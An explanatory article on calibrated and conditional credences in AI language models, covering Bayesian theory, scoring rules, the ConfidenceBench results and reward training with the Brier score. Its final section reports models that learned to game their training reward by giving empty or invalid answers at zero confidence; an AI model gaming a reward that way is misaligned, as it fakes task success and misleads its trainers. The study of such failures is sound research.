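# Calibrated and conditional credences reported by AI systems

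## Credence, calibration and the Bayesian model

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone following a bill through parliament might have a credence of 0.33 that it will become law this year. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can report such numbers too. A model asked how likely the bill is to pass will usually answer with a percentage, and it will usually give a different percentage if asked how likely the bill is to pass if a committee approves it first.

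A model's percentages can be tested for whether they match how often things turn out true, whether they are consistent with the other percentages the model gives, and whether they change by the right amount when new evidence comes in. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the rest. Because the tests concern the model's reports, they don't require first settling whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that people do.

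### Credences now and credences later

The theory behind the tests comes from Bayesian epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with how strongly one ought to believe things and how evidence ought to change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* distinguishes an ordinary credence from a conditional credence, which is the credence in one proposition on the supposition that another is true. The notation P(A|B) stands for the credence in A on the supposition that B, and the ratio formula connects it with ordinary credences:

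P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is not 0.

Let B be the proposition that the committee approves the bill, and A the proposition that the bill becomes law this year. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.4 in B and 0.3 in A and B together, then P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Philosophers disagree about whether this formula defines conditional credence or is a norm that conditional credences should satisfy. The second reading is more useful for language models, because an experimenter can ask for all three credences separately and check whether they satisfy the formula.

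The forecaster holds the conditional credence of 0.75 today, before anyone knows what the committee will do. Suppose the committee approves the bill tomorrow, and the forecaster learns B. The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the axioms of probability don't require the forecaster's new credence in A to be 0.75, because they only constrain credences that somebody holds at the same time. The forecaster could give A a credence of 0.6 tomorrow without breaking any of the axioms, as long as tomorrow's credences are consistent with one another.

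An additional rule, conditionalisation, covers how credences should change with new evidence. On learning B, the new credence in A should equal the old P(A|B). The credences before the update are called priors, and those after it posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the rule as setting the credence in every possibility that B excludes to zero, then scaling up the remaining credences by a common factor until they sum to 1. In the example, two possibilities remain after the committee's approval, that the bill becomes law (0.3) and that it does not (0.1). Dividing both by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 and 0.25, which keeps the ratio between them at three to one.

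The rule applies only if B is everything the forecaster has learned. Real news of a committee vote includes other information, such as the margin, so a posterior other than 0.75 may be correct. An experimenter who compares a model's answer when asked to suppose B with its answer when told that B is true therefore has to make sure that the second prompt adds no other information.

### Calibration, resolution and scores

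A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the claims to which it assigns a probability of 70% are true. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single event that fails to happen after a 90% forecast is very little evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap in each group between the average stated confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Say that a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten of its answers at 90%, and seven of those are right; it gives the other ten at 60%, and six are right. The gap is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, and each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration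 error is 0.10. (Ten answers make a very small group. One more right answer at 90% would have halved the error.)

The Brier score is the mean, over individual answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to verify forecasts and found it hard to agree on a scale of goodness. The calculation for the twenty answers is as follows.

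- At 90%, seven right answers cost 0.1² = 0.01 each and three wrong ones cost 0.9² = 0.81 each, which makes 2.50.
- At 60%, six right answers cost 0.4² = 0.16 each and four wrong ones cost 0.6² = 0.36 each, which makes 2.40.

The total of 4.90, divided by twenty, gives a Brier score of 0.245.

Calibration error and the Brier score can rank forecasters differently, so both are needed. If exactly half the questions in a long yes-or-no list have the answer yes, a forecaster that says 50% every time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. Its forecasts are still useless because they are the same for true and false claims. They lack resolution, the extent to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. A forecaster that says 60% for every true claim and 40% for every false one has a very high calibration error of 0.40, but its Brier score is 0.16, which is better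 because lower scores are better. Anyone who noticed the pattern in its forecasts could use them to answer every question correctly.

The Brier score thus combines calibration and resolution, but one can separate their effects. In the example with twenty answers, 13 are right, or 65%. If the model had said 65% every time, it would have scored 0.2275. Its answers at 90% were right slightly more often than those at 60%, and this resolution lowers the score by 0.0025. Miscalibration raises it by 0.02, which gives the actual score of 0.245. Nearly all of that score comes from the difficulty of the questions, which is a reason not to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions.

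Researchers who want to measure resolution alone often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For stated confidence, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC does not measure calibration, so halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged.

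A score also gives forecasters who care about it an incentive. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. The Brier score is proper. If the forecaster holds probability p and reports q, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score. Under that rule, a forecaster who holds 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it can improve its expected score by exaggerating. The expected calibration error can also be gamed, because a forecaster who knows the overall share of right answers can get a perfect result by reporting that share every time.

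Recalibration adjusts stated probabilities by a rule fitted to the outcomes of past forecasts. In the example, the rule would turn 90% into 70%. The best-known method for neural networks is temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this method rescales a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen to make the observed answers in a held-out set as probable as possible, and that it leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. The method became prominent through *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that neural networks' calibration could get worse even as they made fewer classification errors.

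### Coherence and the Dutch book

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Checking this doesn't require knowing any outcomes. If a model gives a 75% chance that a bill will pass and a 30% chance that it will not, its credences are incoherent whether or not the bill passes, because they add up to more than 100%.

The traditional way to show what is wrong is a Dutch book, a set of bets at the forecaster's own stated odds that guarantees it a loss. Assume that someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. The forecaster above then pays $75 for a ticket on the bill passing and $30 for a ticket on it failing. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $105, collects $100 and loses $5 either way.

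People have long objected that bets don't always reflect credences, since someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet on a claim they are quite sure of. Another objection is that losing money is a practical problem and hardly explains what is wrong with the credences themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the Dutch book argument alongside one based on accuracy, which needs no betting. Suppose the same pair of credences, 0.75 and 0.30, is replaced with 0.725 and 0.275, which sum to 1. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the bill passes, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it fails. The gain is tiny, but the coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, and the forecaster could have known this in advance. Accuracy is perhaps the more natural reason to care about coherence in a language model, which has no money to lose.

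A model can be coherent and still badly wrong, as when it gives 99% to a falsehood and 1% to its negation. It can also be calibrated but incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty bills a 70% chance of passing, and fourteen pass. Asked for the chance that each bill fails, it says 10% for ten of them, of which one fails, and 50% for the other ten, of which five fail. Each probability matches the observed frequency, but the chances of passing and failing add up to 80% for ten bills and 120% for the other ten. Recalibration can also make coherent credences incoherent. If a rule changes 90% to 70% and leaves 10% alone, a pair that summed to 100% now sums to 80%.

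Dutch books also supply an argument for conditionalisation, which, as Hacking saw, the axioms do not require. The earlier forecaster, with P(B) = 0.4 and P(A|B) = 0.75, plans to move their credence in A to 0.6 rather than 0.75 on learning that the committee has approved the bill. A bookmaker who knows of the plan can make a Dutch book against the forecaster in three steps.

1. Today the bookmaker sells the forecaster, for $75, a ticket worth $100 if the bill becomes law, with the money back if the committee rejects the bill.
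2. Also today, the bookmaker sells the forecaster, for $6, a ticket worth $15 if the committee approves.
3. If the committee does approve, the bookmaker buys the first ticket back for $60, which the forecaster now considers a fair price.

If the committee rejects the bill, the forecaster gets the $75 back and loses the $6. If the committee approves it, the forecaster loses $15 on the first ticket and makes $9 on the second, again losing $6 overall. How much this proves is disputed. The argument requires the bookmaker to know the forecaster's plan beforehand, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the main arguments for conditionalisation support a norm about plans: somebody who has a plan for how to respond to learning B should plan to conditionalise. Whether they must then carry out the plan is a separate question. It is even harder to show on these grounds that a language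 model is irrational if it has never produced a plan for a given piece of evidence.

### Getting a number out of a language model

All of this requires a number to test. There are four common ways to get one from a language model, and they can give different numbers for the same question.

A language model works by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, or token. These token probabilities are the most direct numbers available, but they are not in themselves credences in propositions. A model may be certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still give "Canberra" a modest probability as the next word, because the answer could also begin with "It is" or "The capital". Researchers avoid this problem by arranging for the next token to express the model's judgement. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers ask the model whether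 an answer is true or false and take the probability of the word "true". In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the researchers let the model's output run up to "0." and compute an expected confidence from the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. If the model puts half its probability on 7 and half on 9, the result is 0.8, even though the model would hardly ever write that figure.

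Repeated sampling estimates a model's confidence without access to its internals. The model is asked the same question many times, and its confidence is the share of answers that agree, so fourteen identical answers out of twenty give 0.7. The idea, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, is that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model whose training data repeat a popular mistake may give the same wrong answer all twenty times. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) says that sampling takes roughly ten times as much computation as lighter methods, and points out that agreement gives a score for the question, not for any particular chain of reasoning.

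Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes as part of its answer. It is the only one of the four that an ordinary user sees, and it works for any proposition that can be put into words, including conditional ones. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that token probabilities have a theoretical advantage, because they come straight from the distribution the model has learned and do not depend on its ability to describe its own uncertainty. That is true of the distribution over text, but a probability for the proposition must still be derived from it. Training can also disturb the distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that verbalised numbers can be better calibrated than raw token probabilities in models trained with reinforcement learning from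 human feedback, which adapts a model's answers to what people prefer. The same review warns that the result depends on the wording of the prompt and that prompting alone does not reliably correct verbalised numbers, which are usually overconfident.

The last method is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing its output) to predict whether an answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the verbalised confidence of a forecasting model, EF-8B, on 3,020 of its answers. The two had almost the same resolution, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each, but the probe was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for verbalised confidence. Answers to which the model assigned a confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75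 were right 44% of the time.

This shows that the activations contain information from which one can compute a better-calibrated number than the one the model writes. It does not quite show that the model "has" a well-calibrated credence and misreports it. The researchers fitted the probe to right and wrong answers, which partly recalibrates its output, but they did not recalibrate the written number. Probes have also generalised poorly in earlier work that *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites, though the probe for EF-8B kept its advantage on two further sources of questions.

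The four methods are not entirely separate. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that fine-tuning a model for calibration also improved the numbers from digit probabilities and from repeated sampling. This is less surprising given that the paper's sampling method averages the confidence that the model writes beside the most common answer. When two studies disagree about how well calibrated language models are, a useful first check is whether they measured the same thing.

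### The standard Bayesian model

The standard Bayesian model combines the two norms met so far. At any one time an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, and over time they change by conditionalisation and in no other way. In calculations the second norm usually appears as Bayes' theorem, which gives the posterior credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

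Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and an agent starts with equal credence in the two hypotheses. If the coin lands heads, the agent's credence that it is the 40% coin falls from 0.5 to 0.4 (0.4 × 0.5, divided by the overall probability of heads, 0.5). An agent who started with 0.9 credence in that hypothesis would fall to about 0.86 after the same toss. Both agents are coherent and have revised correctly, but they still disagree widely. Subjective Bayesians accept this and allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want further rules, such as spreading credence evenly over possibilities unless there is a reason not to. Neither coherence nor conditionalisation guarantees that either agent's credences will match frequencies in the world.

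The model describes an ideal agent, and no human being fits the description. Its main idealisations are these:

- The agent has a precise credence, an exact real number, in every proposition under consideration and in every combination of them.
- The agent is logically omniscient: it is certain of every logical truth and sees every consequence of what it believes.
- The agent starts from a fixed prior over a set of hypotheses that includes the true one, so it never has to make room for a theory that nobody had thought of.
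- The agent learns its evidence with certainty. A glimpse of a cloudy sky that makes rain somewhat more likely, without making anything certain, does not fit the rule.
- The agent has unlimited computation. Thirty logically independent propositions already generate more than a billion possibilities, and the agent has a credence in each.

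## Fifteen models asked how sure they are

Stated confidence is easiest to test on questions with known answers. Researchers ask a model to answer each question and give the probability that its answer is right, then compare those probabilities with the results. *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, tested fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way.

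### Questions, prompt and score

The benchmark has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. One of the researchers wrote them all without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data. There are fifty questions of each kind:

- **Spatial reasoning.** Somebody puts a marble in a mug that has a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?
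- **High-precision mathematics.** Take the third decimal digit of √867, multiply it by √456 and round to the nearest whole number. (The answer is 85, but anyone who first rounds √867 to 29.445 gets 107.)
- **Word lookup.** Which word comes fifth in the seventh chapter of the second *Harry Potter* book?
- **Unknowable.** What colour was a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026?

The researchers prompted each model to give a letter and the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that the letter was correct. In the prompt, 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. They ran every model through the full set three times and computed a Brier score for each run.

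They chose the Brier score because it is proper. But the prompt never mentions it, so the score can hardly have given the models an incentive to report truthfully.

Some responses contained no usable letter, mostly because OpenAI's models and the older Gemini models declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. The researchers scored each of these as a random letter with 25% confidence, since leaving them out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. The substitute answers are calibrated because a random letter is right a quarter of the time. The substitution matters most for GPT-5 Nano, which gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time.

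The benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline follows from the same reasoning. Someone who guesses every answer and always states 25% confidence has a squared error of 0.75² = 0.5625 for each right answer and 0.25² = 0.0625 for each wrong one. A quarter of the guesses are right, so the average is 0.1875.

### Results by model

The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

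| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| *Human volunteer* | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
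| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
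| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

Five models did worse than the baseline of 0.1875, but that baseline is a poor yardstick for a model that gets only half or two thirds of its answers right. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 57.8% of the time. If it had stated 57.8% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still had a Brier score of 0.244, much worse than the baseline. The last column is a fairer comparison. Claude Opus 4.1 narrowly misses the researchers' baseline but easily beats the constant-confidence score for its accuracy, so its stated confidence did carry information.

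Three models fail even this easier test: Gemini 2.5 Pro very narrowly, Claude Sonnet 4 by a little, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by a wide margin. Anyone who knew Flash-Lite's overall accuracy would have done better to ignore its stated confidence. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the share of right answers hardly varied with the stated confidence. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, but it did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

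Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tie for the best Brier score, 0.103, for different reasons. The appendix of *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* splits the score into reliability (the penalty for miscalibration) minus resolution plus uncertainty, which is the figure in the last column. The split is approximate when answers in the same group have different confidences. By this split, Opus's stated confidence lowered its score by 0.079 from what its accuracy alone would have given it, and Gemini's lowered its score by 0.040. Gemini still tied with Opus because it answered more questions correctly.

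The researchers' main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Five other models had a lower expected calibration error, and GPT-5 Standard, rather than Opus, had the lowest of any model. These differences are small for a test of this size. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 200 answers evenly over ten groups would have an expected calibration error of about 0.07 through chance alone, because with only twenty answers in each group, the share of right answers usually misses the stated confidence by several percentage points. The models did not spread their answers evenly, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that the test cannot rank the best few models by calibration error. A smoothed version of the measure, which doesn't use groups, separates the two leaders more clearly, at 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini.

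Models with the same accuracy give stronger evidence that calibration can vary independently of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got about 69% of their answers right, but Gemini's calibration error was twice as large. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the letter a model chooses, while calibration also depends on the probability it states for that choice.

Calibration still depends partly on accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right can give 100% confidence every time and be nearly calibrated. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found this in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* When they told GPT-4 to reason step by step through school mathematics problems, it got 93.6% of them right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but its stated confidence was useless for finding the wrong answers. A fall in calibration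 error from one generation of models to the next may therefore mean only that the answers have improved.

Within the GPT-5 family, the researchers could vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the underlying model fixed. The Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort. The gap between standard and high is no larger than the variation between runs, so the benefit seems to come from raising effort above the lowest setting.

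Most models correctly treated the unknowable questions as guesses and gave 25%, but the stronger ones were right far more than a quarter of the time, so they were underconfident. Perhaps some options were more plausible than others to someone who has read a lot about Madrid. The prompt may also have contributed, since it gives 25 as the number for a guess. The researchers warn that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions.

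The human comparison is weak. It relies on one volunteer, who answered all the questions once, with internet access and a minute for each. The paper reports the volunteer's accuracy as 88% on mathematics, 92% on spatial reasoning, 56% on word lookup and 28% on the unknowable questions. There were fifty questions of each kind, so these figures average 66%, not the reported 70.5%, and at least one of the figures is wrong. Two models' lead of 0.002 over this one person is very little evidence of how models compare with people in general.

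### Earlier measurements

In 2020, language models were mostly not calibrated. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found that the probabilities the models assigned to answers matched their accuracy poorly.

Two years later, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reported much better results. The models had up to 52 billion parameters, and most had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. When the prompt listed the possible answers with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated over a wide range of subjects. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt. Across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy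 and calibration.

They then asked models to judge their own answers. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true or false. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and showing the model several of its own attempts at the question helped further, at least for short answers. Models judged their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, presumably because a model's own mistakes tend to look plausible to it.

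P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled thirty answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and separated what the model could answer from what it could not, with an AUROC of 0.864. It was less well calibrated on a story-completion task it had not been trained on, where the AUROC fell to 0.606 and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than saying 50% every time. Training on that task as well raised the AUROC to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108. The team had also tried having the model write out P(IK) as a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks.

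Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also worsened calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, though temperature scaling largely repaired this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which plots the model's calibration before and after post-training, became a standard reference for the problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites the report for the concern that this training sacrifices calibration. It suggests that reinforcement learning pushes probability towards the answer people like best, whereas calibration requires each answer's probability to match how often it is right. The effect has lasted into later models. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found Llama-3.1-8B well calibrated on a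 broad set of exam questions before post-training and significantly overconfident after it.

At least one assistant's probabilities were still useful after post-training. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined the probability that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each gave to their chosen option on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

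Those experiments all used probabilities from inside the model, which companies often do not release. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five assistants to write their confidence down, and compared the results with confidence estimated from ten sampled answers to each question. On school science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.219 from sampling and 0.201 from a single stated probability. It fell to 0.056 when the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each. On questions designed around popular misconceptions, the three figures were 0.445, 0.350 and 0.198, the last still poor but much improved. The researchers got the idea of asking for several guesses from evidence that writing down alternatives reduces overconfidence in people. But for Claude 1, a single stated probability did worse than sampling on the science questions (0.265 against 0.216).

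Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results. They asked five models for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions, and most of the stated numbers fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. The average calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Even GPT-4's average AUROC was only 0.627, not far above guessing. Sampling five answers and measuring their agreement helped much more on some subjects than others. For GPT-3.5, it raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927 on school mathematics, but only from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law.

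In ConfidenceBench, the old pattern of high numbers for nearly everything is no longer universal, though Flash-Lite still follows it. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models, gives probabilities across the whole range, and its answers are right more often as the number rises. Eight of the fifteen models have a calibration error below 0.10 when simply asked for a number. The difference between these errors and the 2023 figures doesn't measure progress, because the questions are different and a quarter of the new ones invite the model to admit that it is guessing. One possible cause of the change is training that penalises overconfidence directly.

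None of the fifteen models dates from the second half of 2026. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released that July, reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about, but gives no rate. It adds that Opus 5 makes slightly more false factual claims than its predecessor despite being more accurate overall, which can happen if a model attempts questions that an earlier one would have declined. The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports substantially fewer factual errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged. That is evidence about accuracy, and neither passage gives a calibration figure to compare with those for the fifteen models.

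### Limits of the tests

A model's measured calibration depends on the questions it is asked. Xiong and colleagues, using the same prompt, found that GPT-4's calibration error was 0.085 on business ethics and 0.31 on school mathematics. ConfidenceBench deliberately consists of awkward cases, and a different mix of its four categories would have changed the scores and possibly the models' ranking. All its questions are in English, with four options and one right answer, so it gives little guidance on how confident a model should sound in a long essay. Studies also define calibration error differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers into each of ten groups, while ffrench-Constant and colleagues divided the confidence scale into ten equal ranges. The two methods can give different results for the same answers.

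Grouping can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to forty answers, twenty about mathematics and twenty about books. All twenty mathematics answers are right, but only twelve of the book answers are. Overall, 32 of the 40 answers are right, which is 80%, so the calibration error is zero. Yet the model is badly underconfident about mathematics and overconfident by the same amount about books, and a person who asks it only about books will be misled. ffrench-Constant and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting the gap between average confidence and accuracy for each kind of question. Errors can still cancel within each kind, because the gap averages over answers at every level of confidence.

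Confidence in one's own answer is narrower than credence in an arbitrary proposition. An example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans shows the difference for P(IK). If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about three times in four. A P(IK) of 0.75 would then be perfectly calibrated, but it would reflect the model's success rate, even if the model had no doubt about whether any particular number is composite.

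Listing the options also makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare them with one another. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", so that the model had to judge whether the others were all wrong, both accuracy and calibration got significantly worse. A true-or-false question about an arbitrary claim comes closer to asking for a credence. Their largest model was well calibrated on those questions except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. ConfidenceBench collects one number per question, the model's confidence in its preferred option. If a model gives 60% to option B, the benchmark doesn't show how it would divide the other 40% among A, C and D, or whether its probabilities for all four would add up to 100%.

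## Training a model to state its confidence

ConfidenceBench uses the Brier score to evaluate the confidence that models state. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the same score to train a model with a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those with the highest rewards.

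### Why models learn to guess

The usual reward for training a model to reason is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. Its average reward is 0.1 if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know", so it should always guess. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer given at 99% confidence gets the same 0 as one given at 10%.

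Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward and then asked for its confidence. Nearly all the confidence levels it gave were between 90% and 100%. On subjects outside its training, the answers it gave with 80% to 90% confidence were right only about 30% of the time.

### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Their alternative subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. If the model states confidence q, it earns

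- 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and
- −q² for a wrong one.

A right answer at 90% earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The best report is q = p, as with the Brier score alone. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 50% chance earns 0.25. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the actual chance that it is right.

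The reward for correctness is essential. Without it, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.16 when p is 80%. It can do better by deliberately answering with nonsense at zero confidence, which earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and calibration error were perfect.

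Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic rule charges −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With equal weight on correctness and calibration, an honest report has an expected reward of

p + p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.2, this is 0.2 − 0.32 − 0.18, or about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence again earns 0, so the model would gain by not trying.

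When a model becomes slightly more likely to answer correctly, it earns the reward for correctness more often, but its expected penalty also changes. Greater accuracy lowers the expected total if, at confidence p, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by more than the reward for correctness. Under the Brier score, the right-answer penalty minus the wrong-answer penalty is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a reward of 1 is always enough to prevent this. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed reward is large enough for every question.

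To test whether a model would learn to exploit this loophole, the researchers built a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. Trained with the logarithmic rule, it gave the invalid answer at zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. Trained with the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.02. On ordinary questions, a model trained with the logarithmic rule did not collapse in this way, although it was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than the Brier version.

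### Accuracy and calibration after training

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with about seven billion parameters. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another version on 15,000 mathematics problems. Both versions reasoned, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with it and then wrote a confidence between 0 and 1.

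The table first shows results on the subject the models were trained on. The last three columns show averages over question sets from outside that subject (six sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models).

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy outside | Calibration error outside | AUROC outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
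| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| None, tested on mathematics | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, with Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier reward lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The model trained on correctness alone had a Brier score of 0.37, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that was right 63% of the time and gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same figures.

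Most of the improvement came from lowering the model's confidence overall. Training with the Brier reward reduced the Brier score on HotpotQA to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.235. The rest came from resolution, meaning that the model was somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which the AUROC of 0.69 confirms.

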